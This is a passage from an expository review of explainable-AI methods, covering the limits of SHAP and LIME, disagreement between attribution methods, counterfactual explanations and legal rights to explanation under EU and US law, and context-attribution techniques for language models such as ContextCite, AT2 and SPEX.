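| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with limited slopes | a function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Rule with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
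| Rule without exceptions | – | a decision tree of any depth |

The rules in the last two rows are called anchors. An anchor describes a group that includes the applicant and gives the share of that group that gets the same decision as the applicant. In the loan model, the rule "applicants without a steady job are refused" has no exceptions, so it correctly predicts the decision for everyone in the group.

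SHAP fails on deep trees because the interventional values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its output for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give any predictions to a finite sample of other people without changing the applicant's SHAP values, by placing each person in a tiny leaf that excludes the applicant's exact feature values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so at a fixed depth it can do this for only a limited number of people.

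The result holds even for additive models whose curves are deep trees, which limits Molnar's defence that SHAP follows the curves of an additive model. A SHAP value gives the height of the curve at one point, but unless the curve is known to be smooth, its height nearby could be very different.

No real tree is infinitely deep, so the negative results apply to users who don't know a limit on the model's complexity. The standard for being informative is also low, since an explanation only has to restrict predictions in a tiny region. An explanation that fails even this standard gives an applicant no sound basis for concluding anything about how the model treats other cases. Günther and colleagues consider that less of a problem for developers who use explanations to explore data or debug code.

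### Disagreement between methods

When Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree if they chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They rarely worried about differences in the numbers themselves, since LIME weights and Shapley values are on different scales.

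Krishna and colleagues developed measures based on these complaints. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that both explanations also rank in the same position. If one method ranks the top features as age, prior arrests and sex, and another ranks them as prior arrests, age and race, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

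Researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when they scored the same patches, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

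The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in a feature, while the other two also multiply by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. Comparing two methods' explanations therefore doesn't prove either one true or false.

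When explanations conflict, people have to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners, who said that the two mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. In 86% of their answers about how they resolved such conflicts, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

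*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how closely the methods agree. This could spare users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but a developer would still need another test to show that the agreed explanation was correct.

### Different reasons from models that agree

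Even with a single method, the explanation can depend on which of several similar models the developer chose. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values only on cases where all five models agreed on the prediction, for a total of 93,510 pairwise comparisons.

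The rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. On the COMPAS data, when a tree ensemble and logistic regression both rated defendants high-risk, the main reason given was prior convictions for the tree ensemble and age for logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, because trees can represent interactions while linear models have to spread the effects of interactions over separate features. The size of the gap is uncertain. The models agreed on the yes/no predictions but not necessarily on the probabilities behind them, and their average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the different procedures. With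 LIME, on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

In a further experiment, two versions of the same tree program that differed only in their random seed agreed perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with default settings the seed may have made no difference to the model. In 34.4% of comparisons between two neural networks, the correlation was below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana acknowledges the theory does not explain.

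Both explanations in such a pair may be faithful. If one bank's formula uses steady jobs and another's uses savings, the banks can make the same decisions for different reasons, and each applicant should hear the reason that applied. Neither explanation should be treated as a fact about what makes someone a good borrower. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the correlations between several models' explanations of a case before reporting any of them. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. The thresholds were set on the same datasets, so these figures may be lower elsewhere.

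### Whether explanations help people

Evidence is mixed on whether post-hoc explanations help people find a model's flaws. LIME helped students notice that the wolf classifier relied on snow, but that was a planted flaw that suited the method. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did not understand explanation tools well and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Krishna and colleagues also warn that a misleading explanation could lead people to trust and deploy a racially biased model.

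A correct explanation may not improve decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion in a scan, but doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion to diagnose it or decide what to do next. They recommend measuring whether an explanation helps users do a specific task better, instead of asking whether users find it satisfying. Only 11% of the explainability papers they analysed included a user study.

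A survey of researchers and practitioners suggests that most people who use these methods don't choose them for their reliability. About 71% had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. The most common reasons for choosing a method were ease of use or good documentation (53%) and popularity (47%), while 29% cited rigorous research. To check their explanations, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Also, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem.

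Their goals may explain why most of them still found the methods helpful. More than half wanted to understand patterns in data or debug a model, tasks in which a doubtful explanation can still suggest something to investigate. Only 9% mentioned complying with regulations, where they may have to defend the explanation itself.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle on goals and tests before producing more methods. One objection is that many existing methods are so flawed that building a theory around them would waste effort. They reply that they want clear goals for future methods, not theorems about current ones. Another objection is that developing new methods brings useful results sooner. They answer that shared principles would prevent more wasted work in the long run.

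The third objection is that theory often follows practice, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that deep learning researchers could see their models improving on benchmarks, while explainability has no comparable measure of progress. The near-tie on ROAR and the disagreement over what counts as a correct score support this reply. Benchmarks with planted answers could provide part of such a measure, but only for artificial models and narrowly defined tasks.

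### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports. An explanation card combines the explanation with checks on how the model behaves in similar cases, and is written for the person who will use it.

Günther and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, and the values for a group of patients rise with age. A doctor can't conclude from this that the model would give the patient a higher risk at 53, because the SHAP values of other features can also change with age. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the values for age rise while the patient's predicted risk falls.

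To build the card, the provider finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and plots their SHAP values for age. The provider then varies each patient's age while keeping everything else fixed, and draws the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk as two lines on the same plot. If the lines are close together and follow the SHAP values, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for patients like these. If the lines are far apart, the provider adds a warning to the card against reading the plot this way. The provider is answering the doctor's question by querying the model, which is the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose.

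On another card, a bank advises a refused loan applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. An applicant who didn't know these conditions might follow the advice, change something else in the meantime and be refused again.

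Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative if the provider guarantees that they stay nearly constant across a region containing some share of the population. The region may still be too small to matter, so the card has to state its size. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies meet the transparency requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, the first of which apply from December 2027. For models with strong interactions, a card may only show the doctor that the plot does not reflect how the prediction changes with age.

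## Counterfactual explanations and the legal right to reasons

The advice to save 100 Deutschmarks is a counterfactual explanation: it states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. The bank can find the second figure by running the model on altered inputs, so it doesn't have to describe how the model works.

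Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. EU and US laws now require reasons for some automated decisions, but a reason that helps someone reapply may not help them show that the decision was wrong.

### Finding the smallest change

The loan model has so few inputs that a person can check every combination.

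| Refused applicant | Score | Smallest change that gets the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, no steady job | 50 | a steady job |
| Steady job, high debt | 60 | low debt |
| No steady job, high debt | 40 | a steady job and low debt |

The applicant in the last row needs both changes, because a steady job alone gives a score of 60 and low debt alone gives 50. The bank could truthfully list "no steady job" and "high debt" as its reasons, but the list would not show whether fixing one of them is enough. Shapley values don't show this either. Under the interventional rule, they are −13.75 for the missing job and −8.75 for the high debt, relative to the average applicant.

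When features can take many values, a program has to search. Let f be the model, x the applicant's data and y′ the output the applicant wants. The program looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The program solves this for one value of λ, then repeats with larger values until the output is close enough to y′. For a neural network, it can use the same gradient methods as in training, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

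The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical distance between people's values for feature k and the median. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. Earning £15,000 more then counts as 1.5, and owing £4,000 less counts as 2. The search would recommend the higher income, even though many applicants would find it easier to pay off £4,000. The formula measures how large a change is compared with the differences between people, not how hard it is to make.

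Adding up absolute differences also tends to keep the number of changed features small, which makes the explanation easier to follow. If the differences are squared, changing one feature by 2 gives a total of 4, while changing two features by 1 each gives only 2, so the search favors small changes to every feature. With absolute differences, the total is 2 in both cases.

### Changes nobody can make

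Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against Black students. For each of five students, the researchers searched for changes that would give an average predicted grade.

One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. With plain squared distances, the search returned a meaningless value of −0.3 for race, which is coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the search returned a counterfactual in which the student was white and had a grade average of 5.3. With the formula above, it returned one in which the student was white and scored 33.5 on the test, with the grade average unchanged.

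The student can't follow that advice, but it is evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race. For white students, searches on the same network changed only test scores. A lender could therefore give an applicant a true counterfactual about income while leaving out another about race. Excluding race from the search would make the advice more practical, but it would also hide the evidence of discrimination.

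Górski (2026) makes a similar point about age in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger can't become younger, but can use that information in court.

Sometimes several counterfactuals are equally near. If the bank lowered its threshold to 50 points, an applicant with neither a steady job nor low debt could qualify by changing either one. If the bank mentioned only the job, an applicant who could soon pay off the debt would not learn of the easier option. Wachter and colleagues recommend starting the search from several random points and offering people a varied set of counterfactuals.

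A counterfactual input close to the original may also be impossible in practice. The same mathematics used to find counterfactuals produces adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. Wachter and colleagues caution against relying on counterfactuals for images until researchers can better describe how real images differ from these altered ones.

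### When following the advice fails

Recourse means the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual explanation holds all other factors fixed, but taking one of those steps often changes some of them too.

Under the version of the loan formula that adds 100 points for a steady job and subtracts 100 for savings, an applicant with no job, high debt and no savings scores 40. Changing only the job raises the score to 160, so the nearest counterfactual is to find steady work. In the bank's records, though, everyone with a steady job has savings. If the applicant finds work and starts saving, the score will be 60, and the bank will refuse the loan again.

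Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored such effects. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain, and that counterfactuals are also useful for finding mistakes in a person's records. Holding everything else constant makes sense for that purpose, because if the bank has recorded the wrong debt, correcting the entry won't affect the applicant's job or savings.

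The advice can also stop being valid before the applicant has finished following it. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank whose lender recommends a balance of $14,000. By saving $5,000 a year, the applicant would reach that balance at 34, but a complicated model might refuse a 34-year-old with $14,000, or even one who had saved more than the lender recommended. The applicant can't rule this out without something like an explanation card.

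Even advice that gets an applicant a loan may not be good for the bank. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe recourse as changing both the decision and the real outcome the model is meant to predict, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. If cancelling a credit card raises the score without making repayment more likely, the applicant has changed only the decision. The bank might then change its model, and the advice would stop working for the next applicant.

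### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about what this meant. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) described the question as still open and predicted that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, would settle it. The court did so in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

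A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that CK had not received enough information, but the company provided nothing more. CK then asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling, and that court appointed an expert to help determine what information the company had to give her. The expert said she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said she should receive a list of scores calculated by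 the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show them which of their data the company used. The company can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complex. It also can't simply hand over a formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people challenge a decision and give their side of the story, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

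The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for CK to be told how far changes in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU did not say that a single nearest counterfactual would always be enough.

The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful. "You have no savings" would not meet that standard for the loan model, however reasonable it sounded. CK could not have checked such a claim herself, but the judgment provides for a data protection authority or a court to do so. If a company believes the required information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria cannot keep a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

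The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Górski notes that the CJEU interpreted this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### Other duties in the EU and the United States

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must receive | Position in December 2026 |
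|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | solely automated decisions with significant effects | the procedure and principles actually applied | in force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | a clear explanation, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | applies from November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | decisions with significant effects based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | in practice from 2 December 2027 |
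| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | refusals of credit and similar adverse decisions | specific reasons | in force |

A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for the high-risk systems that Article 86 refers to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) concludes that the right to an explanation follows the same timetable in practice. The delay should matter little to people who apply for consumer credit, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right, and Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides it. The delay matters more to job applicants, who depend mainly on the GDPR until December 2027. The GDPR may not help them if a person made the final decision.

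The Directive also covers more cases than the GDPR, since the automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment. But Górski considers it unclear what explaining the "logic" requires, which could be anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a set of formulas. A Dutch appeal court required companies to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, not how they applied to the person concerned. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's later judgment, which covers the result in the individual case. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), has asked the EU for guidelines on how Article 86 fits with other laws.

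In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons in an adverse action notice, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how this duty applies to complex models, but Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the duty remains. They also list a Colorado law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even specific reasons may not show applicants which changes would be enough to qualify.

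Other areas of law may require different explanations. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derive requirements for explanation methods from fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their general properties match the AI Act's requirements, and places SHAP among the best for faithfulness. The ranking can help a company choose a method, but it can't establish that a particular explanation complies. SHAP can still give the same applicant different reasons depending on the baseline, or from one run to the next.

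### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Górski argues that a technical explanation can meet the literal requirements of these laws without helping anyone. When researchers showed lawyers the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, the lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure how to interpret the highlighted passages. Górski therefore wants lenders to also justify their decisions by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the outcome.

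Górski compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert. A judge's stated reasons have to support the ruling, but nobody expects them to describe the judge's mood or which neurons fired. The judge also can't justify the ruling just by saying that the expert recommended it, and in Górski's view the bank likewise can't justify its decision just by citing the score.

This would make it easier to argue with the bank, but Górski does not fully address the risk that a justification written after the decision can be plausible and legally sound without being faithful. If the bank built its argument around missing savings when the model had used a different rule, the applicant would spend time disputing the wrong point, and nobody would examine the real rule. The CJEU's wording guards against this by requiring a company to explain what it actually did. A justification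 is therefore safest when it accompanies a faithful explanation instead of replacing it.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even a faithful explanation rarely gives someone grounds to overturn a decision. Contesting a refusal requires evidence that it was a mistake, whereas seeking recourse means accepting the refusal as correct and looking for a way to change the outcome.

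They start from the bank's own policy, which is to lend when the chance of repayment exceeds some threshold τ. Given a person's true data x, the bank should lend if

P(repays | x) > τ

but in practice it lends if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file. The bank can make a mistake because the estimate is poor or because the file is wrong. It can also follow its policy perfectly and still refuse someone who would have repaid.

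Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved an almost identical applicant. If such similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. LIME might also show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of getting it, which seems backwards. That suggests the model's estimates are off somewhere near this applicant, but the refusal may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts between explanations and common sense can establish that there is an error somewhere near the case at hand, but not in the case itself, and most models have nearby errors of that kind. Common sense can also mislead, since a bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

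They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reconsider:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** An applicant with savings and low debt but no steady job scores 50 under the original loan formula, but 100 under the equally accurate one that uses savings in place of the job.
- **Wrong data.** If the bank recorded high debt for someone with a steady job and low debt, the score would be 60 instead of 100. To find such mistakes, people need to see their data and test the model with corrected values.
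- **Evidence that the model ignored.** A student accused of cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. An applicant without a steady job could show the bank a signed contract for one.

For the first kind, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of a randomly chosen model being wrong about a person is at least the share of models that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller. If 30 of 100 equally good models approve and 70 refuse, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. This 30% minimum doesn't apply to a given refusal, because if refusal is the correct answer, all 70 models that refuse are right. The disagreement is a good reason for a human to review the case, but it doesn't prove a mistake.

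Wrong data are stronger grounds for contesting a decision, and the CJEU noted in CK's case that the GDPR already gives people a separate right to see their data and check its accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR also supports the rest of their proposal, because it lets people express their point of view, which could include new evidence, and one of its recitals calls for measures to reduce errors. The CJEU has not gone that far, and no judgment they cite requires a lender to train rival models or let applicants query the one it uses.

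Lenders might object that training extra models and reviewing new evidence would be expensive, and that letting people query a model could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the right to contest means little, and that a lender who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

There are also reasons to keep explanations in the process. If a bank holds hundreds of facts about someone, a counterfactual can show which entries are worth checking first. It can also reveal that a decision depended on race or age, which may make the decision unlawful even if the model's prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. BEUC calls an explanation the minimum consumers need to detect mistakes and seek redress, which is compatible with the view that an explanation is not enough. Douglas (2025),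 in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, likewise argues that post-hoc explanations are not a reliable basis for overturning unfair decisions.

A harder problem is that the proposal assumes the bank wants to correct its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that banks and applicants often have conflicting interests, but leave open who should then produce the evidence and who should settle the dispute.

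## Which parts of the prompt led to a language model's answer

A bank can also give a language model an applicant's whole file and ask for a summary. The prompt may contain hundreds of sentences, and the output is text instead of a score. Context attribution applies feature attribution to this situation by scoring parts of the prompt on how much each contributed to the answer, or to one statement in it.

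### What to delete and what to measure

Most context attribution methods work like LIME and SHAP, by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. The user must choose how large those parts are. Scores for single tokens are hard to read in a long prompt, so *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly scores sentences. MExGen, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), starts with large units such as paragraphs. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into sentences, phrases or words, which reduces the number of model runs.

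The user also needs a number to explain. If the model simply answered again after each deletion, its new wording might be hard to compare with the old. The usual solution is to keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it from the shortened prompt:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.36. If deleting a sentence from the prompt reduces the middle probability to 0.05, the product falls to 0.036 and its natural logarithm falls by 2.3. To explain one statement in a longer answer, the program adds up the log probabilities of only that statement's tokens and treats the text before them as given.

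When a company lets customers see only the text its model writes, MExGen measures how similar the new answer is to the original. In one illustration, a model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born. It answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the words "and raised" in the biography, it answers that she was born in Houston. The similarity falls from 1 to 0.4, even though both answers give the same birthplace. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only measures still gave explanations close to those based on probabilities.

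Finally, something has to happen to the gap that a deletion leaves. ContextCite closes it, which can leave a pronoun without the name it refers to. Other methods insert a placeholder, but ordinary language models, unlike Steerling-8B, have not learned to treat one as missing information. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over every token w that could have stood in the gap:

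score = log [ P(answer | prompt) / Σ P(w | rest of prompt) × P(answer | prompt with w) ]

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the original word and 0.1 with any other, and the rest of the prompt makes the original word 50% likely. The answer's average probability is then 0.5, so the word's score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the rest of the prompt made the word certain, its score would be 0, even if the answer depended heavily on it. Like conditional Shapley values, this score measures what a word adds to the information in the other words.

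### Sources that caused an answer and sources that support it

An applicant's file might contain the sentences "Her previous contract ended in March. Her current job is permanent," and a language model might write that she lost her job in March and is out of work. No sentence in the file supports this, but the model would probably not have written it without the sentence about March. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for such causes contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, would find nothing here.

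Many systems that add citations to answers do corroborative attribution, which means they train or prompt the model to cite sources that support its statements. A citation can be correct even if the model learned the fact in training and would have written the same sentence without the source. A supporting source is enough for a reader who wants to check the fact, but a developer trying to find out why the model made a mistake needs to know which sources affected the answer.

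The two kinds of attribution are also useful together, because a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that caused it do not support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a language model was much better at checking its own statements when it could use the sources ContextCite had identified. They also used the method to detect text that an attacker had planted in a document to control the model's answer.

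Finding which parts of a prompt caused an answer is harder without running the model on altered prompts. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a closed model's prompts and responses to judge which sentences belong together. The network can then score new answers without further calls to the closed model. They describe the results as observational rather than causal, so a prompt sentence that closely matches the answer could score highly even if the closed model did not use it.

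### ContextCite

ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with a probability of one half and delete the rest.
3. Calculate p, the probability that the model would write the original answer from what is left.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
5. Repeat with new random deletions, then fit a linear model using the lasso, which sets most weak weights to zero.

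The resulting formula is

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 sets of deletions, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the lasso can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one.

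Suppose, for example, that b is −4 and the two important sentences have weights of 3 and 5. The probability of the answer is 2% with neither sentence, 27% with only the weaker one, 73% with only the stronger one and 98% with both. The effects always add up in log-odds. They generally don't add up in probabilities, although they happen to with these numbers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether so few sentences usually matter. They counted the sentences whose deletion at least halved or doubled a statement's probability. In news summaries and answers based on Wikipedia, this number was often small, even in long texts. They judged attributions partly by deleting text and measuring the change in the answer's log-probability. This kind of test favours leave-one-out scoring, which deletes each sentence separately.

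ContextCite has to repeat its deletions for every new answer. AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoids this by learning which attention heads to trust:

score of source s = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to s)

AT2 learns one weight θₕ per attention head by trying to predict how deleting parts of the prompt affects the answer, using a set of training examples. For a new answer, it only combines attention weights that the model has already computed. In a question about an American football kicker, one head attended strongly to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the distances given in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that make many deletions for every answer. Averaging attention over all heads had worked well for some models and badly for others.

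### Words that act together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that no method with one score per word can fully explain. A model classifies "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but would classify it as negative without "never". The table gives invented scores for the four combinations, where a positive number means praise.

| Words present | Sentiment score |
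|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 4 |
| only "fails" | −3 |
| only "never" | −2 |
| neither | 1 |

With the sentence that has neither word as the baseline, the Shapley values are 2 for "never" and 1 for "fails", so a reader would conclude that "fails" is a word of praise. The best linear formula has these same weights and misses every score in the table by 2.5 points.

SPEX gives scores to groups of words as well as single words. It writes the output as

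f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T)

where S is the set of masked words, the sum covers every group T, and F(T) is the group's strength. A group's term changes sign when an odd number of its words are masked. In the example, the strength is 1 for "never", 0.5 for "fails" and 2.5 for the pair, which add up to 4. Masking "never" flips two of these terms, giving −1 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −3. The pair's strength is the largest, so the explanation correctly draws attention to "never fails".

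A text of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 pairs of words and 8 trillion groups of five. Methods that check every group up to a certain size had handled only about 20 features. SPEX assumes that only a few small groups matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. It then combines the model's outputs to sort the groups' effects into bins. Because few groups matter, many bins contain just one strong effect. To identify the group behind it, SPEX shifts the masks in a planned sequence. Each shift either flips the sign of a group's effect or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in the group, so the pattern of signs identifies the group.

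Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions that require combining information from a text. When random features were masked in long inputs of up to about 1,000 features, SPEX predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. On one set of questions, the groups of features it identified matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

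SPEX's drawback is that it needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it also uses the fact that when a group of features matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In samples from two tasks, removing one feature from one of the strongest groups left a group that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

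ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output, and uses the trees to calculate how strongly each group of parts interacts. Trees suit interactions between words that also have separate effects, because they add words to an interaction one at a time. They might miss a pair of words with no separate effects, since adding either word alone wouldn't improve the prediction. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso like ContextCite's. SHAP had done worse on such tests than always predicting the average output.

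All these tests use random masks that hide about half of the input, so a good result shows that an explanation predicts how the model responds to heavily masked text. The model may have processed the original text differently. The improvement matters only where interactions are strong. An auditor might run the model 2,000 times to investigate one disputed answer, but a search service could hardly do so for every reply.

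### Estimating all single deletions at once

Measuring the effect of deleting each token separately takes one run of the model per token, or 100,000 runs for a book-length prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, the number of runs does not have to grow with the length of the prompt.

The method gives each token a value from 0, when the token is fully present, to 1, when the model's attention ignores it. The output changes smoothly with these values, so a Taylor series can describe it. The series has linear terms, quadratic terms for curvature and pairs of tokens, and higher-order terms. One backward pass gives the linear terms for every token. These alone would be wrong for a token whose effect is strongly curved, the same problem as saturation in gradient methods.

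There are too many higher terms to calculate individually, so the algorithm estimates each token's own higher terms. It turns all the dials together in random directions, measures how the gradient changes, and averages over several directions. It then directly tests the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

The assumption, called stability, is that the higher terms shrink quickly:

size of all terms of order r ≤ α(B)/Bʳ, for every B > 0

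where α(B) must not grow with the length of the prompt. If this holds, the number of calls needed for an error of about ε is proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 times a constant. The proof also shows that no algorithm limited to the same kind of call can do fundamentally better. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run of the model because it also calculates derivatives.

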